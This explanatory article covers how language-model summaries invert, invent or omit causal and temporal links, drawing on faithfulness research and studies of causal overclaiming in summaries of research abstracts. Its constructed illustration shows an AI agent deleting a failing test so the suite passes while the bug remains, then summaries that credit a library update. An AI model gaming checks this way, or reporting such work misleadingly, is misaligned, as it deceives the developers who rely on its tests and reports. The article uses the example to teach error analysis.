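# Causal and temporal errors in summaries and paraphrases written by language models

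## How a summary can get causes and sequences wrong

People often use large language models, which are computer programs that learn to write from very large collections of text, to summarize or reword documents such as research papers, novels and records of doctors' conversations with patients. Causal and temporal errors in these summaries are mistakes about what caused an event or which event came first. They can be hard to notice because every event in the summary may really have happened.

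The errors come in three kinds. In an *inversion*, the summary swaps cause and effect or puts two events in the wrong order. In an *invention*, it asserts a causal link the source does not support, for instance by restating an association (two things that tend to occur together) as a cause. In an *omission*, it reports the events but drops the causal or temporal link between them.

### Faithfulness and truth

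The standard for judging all of these errors is faithfulness, the agreement of a summary with its source, which is different from truth. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024), a collection of summaries with human labels for errors, gives the hypothetical example of a passage stating that water has a smell. A summary of that passage that calls water odorless is true but unfaithful. A faithful summary of a mistaken article repeats the mistake. *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov, 2021) checks a summary only against its article, and classes wrong order and wrong causal links between statements separately from mistakes about who did what.

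Researchers disagree about how strictly to treat true information that a summary adds to its source. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a summary that correctly dates a London mayoral election to 2016 when the article never gives the year. The paper counts this as a hallucination, meaning generated content that the source doesn't support, but accepts such additions if they improve the summary. *Averaging Bias* (2026) uses a stricter rule. It instructs a model that judges summaries one sentence at a time to allow rewording but to mark a sentence unfaithful if it contains any unsupported inference.

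The strict rule seems safer for causes. Anyone can look up the year of an election, but a cause that a language model adds from general knowledge may be the usual one for that kind of event and still be wrong in this case.

A summary may state a link that the source rules out or one that the source merely fails to support. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) uses logical implication to distinguish the two. A summary sentence *contradicts* a document if the document implies that the sentence is false. It is *fabricated* if the document implies neither the sentence nor its opposite, and outside knowledge does not supply what is missing. A separate category covers sentences that follow only with outside knowledge, such as the knowledge that a golfer who wears the green jacket has won the Masters Tournament.

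### "After" and "because"

A causal link is a statement in a text that one event or condition brought about another. A temporal link only places events before, after or during one another. A cause does not come later than its effect, so readers can usually infer something about order from "because", but order alone is much weaker evidence of cause. Someone with a cold might drink herbal tea and be well a week later, but most colds clear up in a week without tea. Logicians call the mistake of crediting the tea *post hoc ergo propter hoc*, "after this, therefore because of this".

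One state can also be a consequence of another without coming after it. In "Susan is underage and can't drink", an example from Wilson and Sperber's *Pragmatics and time* (1998), Susan can't drink because she is underage, but both states hold at once.

"Because" can also introduce a reason for believing something rather than its cause. *DiscoTrack* (2025), a test of how well language models follow connected text, contrasts "Kim fell because Mary pushed her" with "this hat will fit because I've had the same one before". Mary's push caused the fall, but the earlier hat is only the speaker's reason for believing that this one will fit. Similarly, if a programmer's note reads "the bug is gone because the tests pass", the passing tests are evidence that the bug is gone. A summary stating that the tests removed the bug would add a false causal claim, even if it kept the word "because".

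### One log, three faulty summaries

A constructed example makes the kinds of error easier to compare. An AI agent, which is a language model that carries out a task in steps using tools such as a code editor, is working on a program that comes with automatic tests. Each test runs part of the program and compares the result with the right answer.

*Constructed log:*

1. The agent runs the tests. They fail, because one check on the handling of dates gets a wrong answer.
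2. The agent updates the date library, a package of ready-made code that the program relies on.
3. The agent runs the tests again. The same check still fails.
4. The agent deletes that check.
5. The agent runs the tests a third time. They pass, because the failing check is gone.

At the end the program still handles dates wrongly. Each of the following summaries hides that, and each uses only events that occurred.

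A summary can invert cause and effect. In the log, deleting the check made the tests pass, but a summary might read, "The tests passed, so the agent deleted the check." A reader would conclude that the agent had repaired the program and then removed a check it no longer needed. Reversing only the order of events can mislead in a similar way. "The agent deleted the check, then updated the library, and the tests passed" makes the update the last step before the pass, so a reader would credit the update.

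A summary can invent a cause, as in "The tests passed because the agent updated the library." A reader would conclude that the date bug is fixed, and might release the program. Ding and colleagues would class this sentence as a contradiction, because the log records a different reason for the pass and shows the check still failing after the update. If the log lacked step 3 and the reason stated in step 5, the same sentence would be a fabrication instead, because nothing in the log would rule it out. A checker that looked only for contradictions would then miss it.

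A summary can mislead by omission, as in "The tests failed. The agent updated the library and deleted a check. The tests passed." Each statement is true and the events are in the right order, but the summary leaves out the link between the deletion and the pass. It also leaves out the second failure, which would have shown a careful reader that updating the library didn't fix the problem. Many readers would assume that the update made the tests pass and that the deletion was routine cleanup, the same false belief they would get from a summary that explicitly credited the update.

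The usual tests of faithfulness can therefore miss omissions. The log supports each sentence of that last summary, so a procedure that judges sentences one at a time would pass all of them. So would claim decomposition, which splits a summary into short claims and checks each against the source. Since every summary has to leave things out, a narrower test would count an omission as a fault only when restoring the missing link would change the reader's conclusion, as it clearly would here.

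### Where condensing and rewording put links at risk

Readers fill gaps without noticing. In "John dropped the glass and it broke", no word means "because", yet people assume that the drop broke the glass, and that it broke at once. In "They planted an acorn and it grew", they allow for some time to pass. Wilson and Sperber explain the difference by what hearers know about glasses and acorns, together with their expectation that a speaker is telling them something relevant. Similarly, readers of the omission summary know that updating a library is an ordinary way to repair a program, so they infer that the update fixed it.

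**Merging sentences** can reverse this inference. In "The glass broke. John dropped it.", the second sentence naturally reads as the explanation for the first. Wilson and Sperber point out that this reading is generally no longer available once "and" joins the two, so in "The glass broke and John dropped it", the glass breaks first. The same thing can happen to the log. "The tests passed. The agent deleted the failing check." can still mean that the deletion explains the pass, but "The tests passed and the agent deleted the failing check" puts the pass first, which inverts the order of events.

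Whether the merged sentence is false or only misleading depends on whether the sequence or cause it suggests is part of what it states. The philosopher Paul Grice held that "and" means no more than it does in logic, where "P and Q" is true whenever both parts are, in either order. On his view, the hearer infers any sequence or cause, and the merged sentence is literally true. Wilson and Sperber answer with cases like "If someone leaves a manhole uncovered and you break your leg, sue." This advice applies only if the uncovered manhole caused the injury, so the causal link is part of the condition. If they are right, a checker should fail the merged sentence. Their view seems more useful for summaries, since people act on what they understand a sentence to mean.

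**Replacing "because" with "and" or "after"** weakens the causal link even though the summary keeps every event. Othman (2020), in *Causal relations on a cline of explicitness*, ranks English expressions of cause by how openly they mark it. "Because" ranks well above "and", which Othman calls vague because the reader has to work out the relation. Webber, Prasad and colleagues, who labelled the relations between parts of a text in a large collection of English, found that "and" between verb phrases can express result, temporal sequence or concession. Concession is the "although" sense, as in "the agent updated the library and still got the error". "After" states the order of events but not whether one caused the other. "The tests passed after the agent updated the library" matches the log, but many readers will infer that the update made the tests pass.

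Readers can reject such inferences when they know facts that rule them out. Blochowiak and Castelain, in *How logical is natural language conjunction?*, give the example of a man who went to the railway station and bought his ticket online at home. "And" would normally suggest that he went to the station first, but readers know that people usually buy online tickets before they travel. Someone who has only the summary of a log usually lacks the facts needed to reject a wrong reading, because those facts were in the log.

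A single small word can change whether a sentence implies a cause. Blochowiak and Castelain also discuss a newspaper report "that a new mayor was elected and there was a riot", which suggests that the election set off the riot. Adding a second "that" before "there was a riot" removes the suggestion and leaves two separate items of news. A writer editing the sentence for style could add or delete that word without thinking about causes.

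**Turning verbs into nouns** is attractive in a summary because it fits more into fewer words. In one of Othman's examples, a clause saying that if one takes alcohol, one's brain rapidly becomes dull is shortened to "alcohol's rapid dulling effect on the brain". A reader can no longer tell whether the original gave a condition or a time. Similarly, the log might become "test success following library update and check removal", which has no tense and doesn't show whether the update or the removal came first, or what caused the success. Nouns can keep a link if the verb between them expresses it, as in "the removal of the check caused the test success".

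To switch a sentence between active and passive, a writer must swap the nouns and change the form of the verb. "The deletion produced the pass" becomes "The pass was produced by the deletion". Making only one of these changes reverses cause and effect, as in "The pass produced the deletion". The passive also lets a writer leave out who acted. A reader of "The check was deleted and the tests passed" cannot tell whether the agent removed the check or a person had decided that it was obsolete.

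**Moving the effect to the front** is natural in a summary, since the outcome is often what people want to know. It does no harm as long as a word such as "because" moves with it. This paraphrase of the log is sound:

"All the tests now pass, but only because the agent deleted the check that kept failing; updating the library had not helped."

This summary begins with step 5 and works back through the deletion to the update. That nearly reverses the log's order, but every link still runs in its original direction. A checker that compared only the order of mention would flag this summary and pass the one with the omission, which follows the log's order throughout.

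### Measuring how well a checker works

A checker is a person or program that labels summaries as faulty or sound. Its *recall* is the share of faulty summaries that it flags. If 10 summaries are faulty and the checker flags 6 of them, its recall is 60%.

Recall alone is easy to inflate, because a checker that flags every summary scores 100%. Accuracy, the share of all labels that are correct, can also be misleading when errors are rare. If 10 of 100 summaries contain errors, a checker that passes every summary is 90% accurate but finds none of the errors.

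*Balanced accuracy* deals with both problems by averaging the share of faulty summaries that the checker catches and the share of sound summaries that it passes:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (faulty summaries caught ÷ all faulty summaries + sound summaries passed ÷ all sound summaries)

Suppose the checker with 60% recall also passes 81 of the 90 sound summaries, or 90%. Its plain accuracy is 87%, which is lower than the 90% of the checker that never flags anything. But its balanced accuracy is (60 + 90) ÷ 2 = 75%, while the checker that never flags anything gets (0 + 100) ÷ 2 = 50%. Flagging everything also gets 50%, as does guessing by coin toss, on average. *SummaC* (2021), a standard test for programs that check summaries, uses balanced accuracy because the mix of sound and faulty summaries varies widely across the datasets it combines.

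A checker can have a good overall score and still miss every error of one type. Suppose the 10 faulty summaries consist of 4 inversions, 4 inventions and 2 omissions, and the checker catches 3 inversions and 3 inventions. Its recall is 75% for inversions, 75% for inventions and zero for omissions, but neither the 60% nor the 75% overall shows this. Two omissions are too few to prove much about the checker, but a reader who saw only the overall figure would not know there was a possible problem to investigate.

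## Research abstracts: associations that become causes

A study's design limits which causal claims its data can support, and most papers describe that design, so it is fairly easy to tell when a summary has invented a cause. Software that writes up medical consultations also invents causes, but a conversation has no study design to check them against. Several groups have therefore tested language models on research abstracts.

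### What a snapshot can show

A cross-sectional study collects its data at a single moment. Researchers might ask 80 undergraduates how much they use social media and how anxious they feel, and find that the heavier users report slightly more anxiety. *Narrative License*, a web page by the Computational Social Science Lab at the University of Pennsylvania, contrasts a finding like this with an overclaimed version, "We show that social media use causes increased anxiety".

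The data don't justify the second sentence. Social media may make students anxious, but anxious students may also turn to social media for distraction, and poor sleep or loneliness could increase both anxiety and social media use. A single survey can't distinguish between these explanations because it doesn't record which came first, or how anxious the same students would have been if they had used social media less. Sometimes reverse causation can be ruled out. If older students were more anxious, for example, anxiety couldn't have caused their age. But older and younger students differ in other ways, and any of those differences might be the real cause.

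A randomized trial avoids most of this by letting chance decide who gets a treatment, so the groups otherwise differ only by luck. The news site Silicon Canals describes how randomized trials overturned a causal reading of the Nurses' Health Study, which had linked estrogen therapy after menopause to a lower risk of heart disease. The trials showed the opposite, with benefits only for younger women. The study had followed its participants for years, so it had evidence of what came first, which a snapshot lacks. *Who is more likely to make causal claims in observational studies?* points out that some trials would be infeasible or unethical, so researchers still need observational studies, which record what people do without assigning them to anything, but they have to word the results carefully.

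### How often the authors overclaim first

Calvin Isch, Timothy Dörr, Neil Fasching, Grace Jennings and Duncan Watts examined 194,631 cross-sectional social science articles in a study published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026. On average, 46% had causal language in the title or abstract. The annual rate rose from 20% in 2000 to 60% in 2024, according to the paper's abstract, which Marginal Revolution reproduces in *Overreaching causal language in the social sciences* (2026).

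According to Silicon Canals, Isch and colleagues searched five databases for keywords that suggest cross-sectional methods, then removed any study that followed people over time or used a design that can support a causal claim under explicit assumptions. There were too many abstracts for people to read, so the team had GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, label a set of texts as causal or not, and compared its labels with those of expert coders. They then used GPT-4o's labels to train a smaller model, which coded the full collection.

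GPT-4o rarely called a text causal when the experts disagreed, but it missed some texts that they called causal, so the authors conclude that 46% is probably a slight underestimate. The figure could also be too high, because some of the articles were not strictly cross-sectional and may have had designs that justified their causal wording. When two of the authors checked a sample from prestigious journals by hand, only 68% of the articles were strictly cross-sectional.

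Human writers were overstating causes in health research before language models were used to summarize it. Earlier counts found this in about a third to half of papers. *Position* (2024), a paper on causal methods in science, collects several of these counts. One found inappropriate causal wording in the title or abstract of 31% of observational papers published in four leading obesity and nutrition journals in 2006. Another found misleading causal language in 53% of abstracts of non-randomized treatment studies from one family of medical journals. A third count covered the 50 health studies shared most on social media in 2015. Expert reviewers judged the wording too strong for the evidence in 34% of the academic papers and 48% of the media articles about them.

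A model that summarizes such an abstract may therefore repeat a causal claim that the study's evidence doesn't support. The summary is still faithful to the abstract, so a test has to distinguish this error from causal claims that the model adds.

### Copying a cause and adding one

Isch and colleagues ran an experiment that allows the separation. They took 28 real abstracts with causal wording from top journals and prepared four versions of each. One was the original. In another they kept the content but rewrote it in strictly associational language, so that a sentence like "social media use increases anxiety" might become "social media use is associated with anxiety". A third version kept the original wording and added a short note, explaining that the study was cross-sectional and could not establish causality on its own. The last had the same note plus feedback, labelled as coming from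 an AI, on the problems of interpretation. Both GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, and human readers summarized these texts. Silicon Canals gives the share of summaries that contained a causal claim:

| Version of the abstract | GPT-4.1's summaries | Readers' summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with causal wording | 99.3% | 71.3% |
| Rewritten in associational wording | 89.8% | 49.6% |
| Original plus methods note | 41.7% | 64.2% |
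| Original plus note and "AI" feedback | 30.3% | 59.4% |

GPT-4.1 added a causal claim to 89.8% of its summaries of abstracts that made none. This is much stronger evidence against the model than the 99.3% figure. That figure comes from abstracts that did make causal claims, so a summary that repeated them was only copying. By the definitions used for the agent's log, the added claims are inventions. A search for contradictions would miss most of them, because "X is associated with Y" doesn't rule out that X causes Y.

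The two versions with notes are harder to classify. Each contained a causal sentence and, next to it, a note warning that the study couldn't support that sentence. A summary that kept the sentence but dropped the note made an error closer to omission than to invention. The omission matters because restoring the note would change the reader's conclusion.

Some authors are more careful about causal claims in the abstract than in the rest of the paper. Isch and colleagues compared abstracts with full texts for 100 articles, including 25 whose abstracts were purely descriptive. In 11 of those 25, they found an unhedged causal claim (one without a "may" or "might") in the full text. A summary that adds a causal claim to such an abstract is unfaithful to the abstract but could happen to agree with the paper. GPT-4.1's additions would still be errors, because it was summarizing abstracts that gave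 no grounds for them.

### What the readers did

The readers were US adults with at least a bachelor's degree, recruited through the research platform Prolific. Of the 1,105 participants, 887 read an abstract in one of the four versions. The other 218, an exploratory group, reported their beliefs about the topic before and after reading.

Isch and colleagues measured the effect on readers in three ways, with mixed results. When they asked directly whether the study provided causal evidence, all three altered versions reduced agreement, though Silicon Canals reports that the average answer stayed on the "agree" side of a seven-point scale. When participants summarized the study in their own words, the share of causal summaries fell from 71.3% to 64.2% with the methods note, which was not a statistically significant difference. When the researchers asked whether changing the first variable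 would change the outcome, a causal question that avoids the word "cause", they found no significant effect of any version.

A reader could understand the warning well enough to answer a question about it and still write "X increases Y" a moment later. About half of the people who read the rewritten abstracts also wrote causal statements, even though those abstracts contained no causal claims.

The table doesn't show that people summarize research more faithfully than language models do. Isch and colleagues caution that the two experiments answer different questions. One column describes hundreds of readers, who each wrote about a single abstract in a survey, and the other describes one model. As far as Isch and colleagues know, the readers were not practising social scientists, so they can't represent the experts who might otherwise write summaries. Length could also matter, since a longer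 summary has more places for a causal claim to appear.

Comparisons within each column are safer. Rewriting the abstract was the most helpful change for readers and the least helpful for GPT-4.1, while the notes helped GPT-4.1 far more than they helped readers. A plausible reason is that developers train language models to follow instructions and a note about what a study cannot establish works much like one, whereas people seem to have treated it as background.

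Another experiment suggests that the general public may be even less sensitive to causal wording than these graduates. Busch (2026) reports in *Correlation or causation?* that researchers at Arizona State University asked people whether they agreed with statements about the painkiller Tylenol and autism. The statements used "causes", "increases risk" or "a mere link". The researchers expected people to agree most with the weakest wording, but people agreed with all three at similar rates, except that participants with a college degree were less likely to agree with "causes". The experiment measured people's beliefs, so it is not evidence about Tylenol, and it did not involve writing summaries. Still, if many readers take "linked to" to mean "caused by", careful wording in a summary will only partly protect them.

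### How the request changes the summary

*Are UFOs Driving Innovation?* (Carro, Gauna Selasco and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of this error in headlines, which are about the shortest summaries there are. The researchers collected 100 abstracts about spurious correlations, pairs of statistics that rise and fall together without any plausible connection, and asked three models to act as journalists and write a news headline for each. One of the study's example headlines is "Balloon Boy Meme Blows Up Fiji's Wind Power". GPT-4o-Mini implied a cause in 35% of its headlines and Gemini-1.5-Pro in 34%, counting those softened with "may" or "might". Claude-3.5-Sonnet had the lowest rate.

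In a second task, the request was worded as if the abstract had shown causation. All three models then wrote more causal headlines, and GPT-4o-Mini had the largest increase, at 17%. A user who misunderstands a study can therefore get a summary that confirms the misunderstanding.

Carro, Gauna Selasco and colleagues repeated the headline test with 1,000 abstracts later that year, in *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (2024). The rates were 35.4% for GPT-4o-Mini, 28.9% for Gemini-1.5-Pro and 17.5% for Claude-3.5-Sonnet. For comparison, they cite an earlier study that found this kind of exaggeration in 22% of press releases written by people. But some of the 1,000 abstracts already used causal wording, so the rates include causal claims the models copied as well as ones they invented.

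Isch and colleagues tested newer models in a second experiment. GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek Chat-V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each summarized 100 articles under four prompts. One prompt asked for plain language at an eighth-grade reading level, and another asked for the real-world significance of the research. Silicon Canals reports that with either of these prompts, every model's summaries contained unhedged causal claims more often than the abstracts did.

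If summaries make unhedged causal claims more often than their sources do, copying alone can't explain the difference. For example, if 30 of 100 abstracts made such claims and 45 of the summaries did, the model must have strengthened or added a claim in at least 15 cases. The number could be higher, because the model might also have weakened a few claims from the abstracts. The paper's abstract mentions both the removal of hedges and the introduction of causes where the articles had only associations.

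A prompt to write for a thirteen-year-old probably has that effect because "raises" is simpler than "is associated with." A request for real-world significance is worse, because most people care about a correlation only if acting on it would change something. *When Causality is Overstated, AI Can Help or Make It Worse*, an article from the researchers' own school, the Annenberg School for Communication, stresses that AI is becoming a common way for people to understand research. Both requests are ordinary ones that these people are likely to make.

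Another prompt, with an explicit request for caution, reduced causal language to an average of 5.0% across the five models, by far the best result in either experiment. But Silicon Canals notes that, according to the paper's main text, caution reduced causal language in every model except GPT-4.1. An average of 5.0% across five models could include one model with a rate as high as 25%. Giving the models the full paper instead of the abstract made no detectable difference under any prompt, so the lack of a methods section doesn't seem to be the problem.

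The remedy has a drawback that the percentages don't measure. Suppose researchers write, based on a single survey, that social media "increases" anxiety, and a cautious summary reports that the two are "associated". The summary is closer to the evidence but less faithful to the researchers' claim. That helps readers who want to know what the data support, but it hides the claim that deserved criticism from anyone assessing the researchers, such as a reviewer or a journalist checking a dispute. A better request would ask for both the claim and the study design. It might produce a summary that is faithful without being misleading, such as "The researchers write that social media increases anxiety, but their evidence is a single survey."

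#### When the user wants advice

Requests for advice can make models even less cautious about causal claims. In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, Okumura (2026) gave four models short descriptions of correlations, such as a 15% fall in labor costs at firms that had adopted AI. None justified a causal conclusion, since firms that adopt AI may, for example, differ in size or industry from those that don't. In one condition, Okumura asked the models to examine the data "academically and logically from the perspective of causal relationships". In the other, the request was for advice on a management decision, in a form suitable for a meeting.

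Okumura counted a response as cautious if it named a specific alternative explanation, such as a hidden third factor or a cause running the other way. Vague reservations like "please consider carefully" didn't count. Each model was cautious in 91.7% to 100% of its responses under the academic prompt, but in only 6.7% to 18.3% under the advisory prompt. Nearly all the cautious advice came from one scenario, in which the user asked "How should we judge this?" In the other five scenarios, the user wanted a recommendation or help in explaining one, and only 1 response in 200 was cautious.

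The models could recognize the problem when someone raised it. After the advisory answers, Okumura asked each model to reconsider its judgment "from the perspective of causal relationships". The share of incautious responses that became cautious ranged from 71.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 100% for GPT 5.5.

This experiment tested advice, not summaries. Its academic prompt also mentioned causal relationships, so the models may have been responding to that phrase rather than to the academic setting. A response that failed the test hadn't necessarily asserted a false cause, since it might only have left out the alternatives. But the result fits what Isch and colleagues found with summaries. A model can express the distinction between association and cause and still drop it when the request calls for something simple or useful. An easy precaution for someone who wants a summary is to mention causation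 in the request or ask about it afterwards.

### Broader claims and causal claims

A general request for accuracy may make summaries less accurate. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the scientific texts they came from. Asking the models to avoid inaccuracies made overly broad conclusions more likely than a simple prompt did. DeepSeek's summaries of medical abstracts contained a broad conclusion 46% of the time with the simple prompt and 87% with the accuracy prompt, compared with 20% for the abstracts themselves. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the rate fell from 31% with the simple prompt to 24% with the accuracy prompt.

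Drawing too broad a conclusion is a different error from inventing a cause, although news stories could easily confuse the two. Peters and Chin-Yee looked for three changes that broaden a conclusion. A summary might turn a result about a counted group into a statement about a whole category, as in "parental warmth is protective". It might move a result from the past tense to the present, which suggests that it holds beyond the people studied. Or it might turn a description into a recommendation, for example by changing a finding that patients benefited from a therapy into advice to prescribe it.

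A summary of the survey of 80 undergraduates can make either error without the other. "Students who use social media more are more anxious" extends the result from 80 people to students everywhere, but it doesn't assert a cause. "Using social media more made these 80 undergraduates more anxious" is limited to the people surveyed, but it asserts a cause that the survey can't support. "Social media makes students anxious" makes both errors. Summaries of medical research often get the cause right but the scope wrong. For example, a randomized trial can show that a drug lowers blood pressure in men over 60, and a summary may then report that the drug lowers blood pressure without mentioning that group.

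The errors overlap most in recommendations. Advice to cut down on social media makes sense only if doing so would reduce anxiety, so it implies a cause even if the summary never states one. Peters and Chin-Yee would count the change as a broader generalization. A checker for invented causes should count it too, but would probably miss it if it looks for words like "causes" or "leads to".

Their headline results therefore don't measure how often models invent causation. Across all the abstracts, the odds of a broad conclusion were about twice as high in model summaries as in the originals. For full-length medical articles, the odds were nearly five times as high in model summaries as in those experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. Summaries from six of the ten models were significantly broader than the abstracts, while those from the three Claude models and GPT-3.5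 Turbo were not. Newer models tended to do worse, so progress alone may not fix such errors.

Peters and Chin-Yee tested whether summaries were faithful to the abstracts, not whether the abstracts' conclusions were justified. They counted any broadening beyond the abstract against the summary. Their test was in one respect stricter than a comparison of totals, because they also counted the cases in which an abstract had no broad conclusion but its summary did. ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B had the highest rates of these cases, up to 61% and 73%. A similar abstract-by-abstract count for causes would be the most direct measure of how often summaries contain causal claims that the abstracts don't.

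Peters and Chin-Yee's evidence doesn't contradict the success of the caution prompt, because the two studies used different models and measured different errors. An instruction to "avoid inaccuracies" doesn't tell a model which inaccuracies matter, whereas an instruction to be cautious addresses the problem more directly. Peters and Chin-Yee got better results by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how predictable a model's output is. At 0, the most predictable setting, the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower than at 0.7.

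### Did the classifier produce the result?

Isch and colleagues used software to decide which summaries were causal, and it may have mistaken ordinary scientific phrasing for causal claims, because causal wording varies in strength. In *Causal and associational language in observational health research*, three reviewers rated abstracts from 18 prominent journals by how strongly they implied a cause. They rated 13.8% as having no causal implication, 34.2% as weak, 33.2% as moderate and 18.7% as strong. A yes-or-no classification of the same abstracts would count 19% as causal if it included only the strong ratings, and 86% if it also included the weak and moderate ones.

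Software can learn to make such distinctions fairly consistently. *Causal Language in Observational Studies* (2025) trained a model on 3,061 sentences to tell apart direct causal claims, hedged ones, correlations and sentences that made no claim. Its average score was 0.89, where 1 is perfect. But that model classified the conclusions of abstracts, and a different classifier coded GPT-4.1's summaries, so the score doesn't show how accurate that coding was.

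The results for GPT-4.1 contain a partial check of their own. With the methods note and the feedback, the software flagged only 30.3% of the summaries. If it had been flagging sound summaries at a higher rate than that, the total could not have been so low. So take the worst case, in which it wrongly flagged 30.3% of all sound summaries and never missed a causal one. The 89.8% for the rewritten abstracts would then shrink as follows:

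true share of causal summaries = (0.898 − 0.303) ÷ (1 − 0.303) ≈ 0.85

Even then, GPT-4.1 would have added a cause to about 85% of the summaries. This argument depends on false alarms being equally common for both versions of the abstract. They may not have been, since a summary that ends with "this study cannot show causation" is probably easier to code correctly. But the false alarm rates would have to differ greatly to reduce 89.8% to a small number.

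The same reasoning can't rule out a high rate of false alarms in the readers' results, because their lowest figure is 49.6%, for the rewritten abstracts. It seems safer to say that many readers added a cause than to say that half did.

Hand coding supports the existence of the error, but at rates far below 89.8%. Three members of the team behind Carro and colleagues' first headline study labelled every headline and agreed closely, scoring 0.80 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected from chance and 1 is perfect. They found causal headlines even though the abstracts reported absurd correlations, such as one between internet memes and wind power. Models may well make the error more often when a causal link is plausible, as it is in most of the abstracts people ask about.

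The most encouraging figure, the 5.0% under the caution prompt, may also be the most vulnerable to classifier error. False alarms would make it too high, but missed claims would make it too low, and the classifier might miss a causal claim when a model avoids "causes" and writes that one thing "plays a role in" another. If the classifier caught only half of the causal claims, the true rate would be about 10%. That would still be a large improvement, and people could check the rate by reading a few hundred of the cautious summaries.

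## Texts that tell the effect first or contradict what the model believes

GPT-4.1 added causes to research abstracts that didn't state any. Models can also misread causes that a text does state. This happens more often when the text mentions the effect before the cause, as news reports and summaries often do, and when the stated cause conflicts with what the model learned in training. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which models answered questions about short stories. A large experiment on summaries found a related problem, but the most serious error in those summaries was reversing whether the source affirmed a claim, not swapping cause and effect.

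### One story told in two directions

In *LLMs Struggle to Balance Reasoning and World Knowledge in Causal Narrative Understanding*, Yamin, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested whether the order in which a story tells its events matters. Their paper, published at the machine learning conference ICLR, revises an earlier one, *Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives* (2024).

The researchers built their stories from causal chains, in which each event causes the next. If A causes B and B causes C, A is a direct cause of B and an indirect cause of C. They had a language model generate random events, joined some of these into chains of 4 to 20 events, and had the model write one sentence for each link. Each sentence had to make clear that the effect would not have happened without the cause. Because the researchers had set up the chain, they knew the right answer to every question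 about it.

A forward telling of a causal chain gives each cause before its effect, while a reverse telling starts with the last event and works back, naming each effect before its cause. In one chain, an art exhibition leads to a wine tasting, which leads to a charity fundraiser. GPT-4o's reverse telling begins, "The charity fundraiser was made possible because of the successful wine tasting event". It then gives the exhibition, which drew a sophisticated audience, as the reason for the tasting.

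A forward telling might read, "The exhibition drew a sophisticated audience, so the organizers held a wine tasting. The tasting attracted generous patrons, who made the fundraiser possible." Both versions state the same links explicitly, and in both the exhibition caused the fundraiser by way of the tasting. Ambiguity therefore can't explain a model's error here, as it might for "The glass broke. John dropped it," where the reader has to infer the link.

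The researchers also checked that people could follow the stories. For the 2024 version, authors who had not seen the chains read 100 stories and worked out the correct order for 98 of them. For the revision, three graduate students from outside the team did the check, with two reading each story. Both readers recovered the exact chain for 98% of 150 stories. But the students only put a list of events in order and didn't answer the yes-or-no questions that the models later got wrong, so the check doesn't show how well people would have done on those.

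### Five ways to ask the question

The models had to say whether one event in a story caused another, directly or indirectly. Yamin and colleagues compared five methods:

- *Standard:* the model reads the story and answers yes or no.
- *Chain of thought:* the model reasons step by step before it answers.
- *In-context examples:* before the question, the model sees four short stories with correct answers. Two of them name effects before their causes.
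- *Graph:* the model writes out the whole chain, and a simple program reads the answer from it.
- *Story plus graph:* the model writes out the chain, then receives both the chain and the story and answers the question.

GPT-4o did very well on forward tellings with all three methods that used only the story. It did much worse on reverse tellings, and its accuracy tended to fall further as the chains grew longer. Neither step-by-step reasoning nor worked examples helped much. The graph method was as accurate on reverse tellings as on forward ones. The paper plots these results without exact values, but it gives the graph method's advantage on reverse tellings as about 50%.

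Yamin and colleagues attribute the errors to a shortcut, treating whatever the story mentions first as the cause. When the fundraiser story is told in reverse, the fundraiser comes first and the exhibition last. A model using this shortcut would deny that the exhibition led to the fundraiser, and might agree that the fundraiser led to the exhibition. A summary with the same mistake would be an inversion, such as "A charity fundraiser led to a wine tasting and then to an art exhibition."

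*LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support* (2025) describes a test using texts from encyclopedias, news and scientific writing, each rewritten in a cause-first and an effect-first version. Some models were significantly worse at judging causal relationships in the effect-first version, especially when no explicit word marked the link. Summaries often lose words like "because", so a model that later works from a summary that starts with the outcome may face both difficulties.

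It isn't clear where the shortcut comes from. *Are Large Language Models Temporally Grounded?* (Qiu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) reports only a weak correlation between the order of sentences and the order of events in the kind of text that models train on. This weakens the obvious explanation, that models learn the shortcut because most texts tell events in the order they happened.

### When the model already has an answer

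A model may also answer from general knowledge and ignore the story. To test this, Yamin and colleagues wrote stories with unusual causal links. In one, a stressful job causes a lack of sleep, which makes a woman unexpectedly happy, and her happiness improves her thinking. The job therefore leads to her happiness, but a model that relied on what stressful jobs usually do would say that it didn't. All of these stories were told in the order the events happened, so the order of telling couldn't explain the errors.

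Invented stories like this may seem an unfair test, so the researchers also used causal chains from CauseNet, a database of causal claims from Wikipedia and other web pages. They asked the model about pairs of events in these chains and counted a pair as conflicting with its prior knowledge if it labeled a causal link between them atypical. About 5% of the relations conflicted. One example was a path from streambank erosion to higher prices, which is unusual but not absurd.

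The researchers then compared 100 stories that contained conflicts with 100 that didn't. Some stories used sentences written by a model, and others used sentences from the web pages. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model from Meta.

| Model and type of story | Conflict? | Standard | Chain of thought | Graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, model-written | No | 99.8 | 99.6 | 99.9 |
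| GPT-4o, model-written | Yes | 67.2 | 73.1 | 98.7 |
| GPT-4o, web sentences | No | 90.9 | 89.2 | 97.9 |
| GPT-4o, web sentences | Yes | 52.1 | 57.6 | 93.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, model-written | No | 88.4 | 83.7 | 99.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, model-written | Yes | 61.4 | 57.9 | 98.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, web sentences | No | 81.6 | 79.2 | 95.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, web sentences | Yes | 48.8 | 49.9 | 93.2 |

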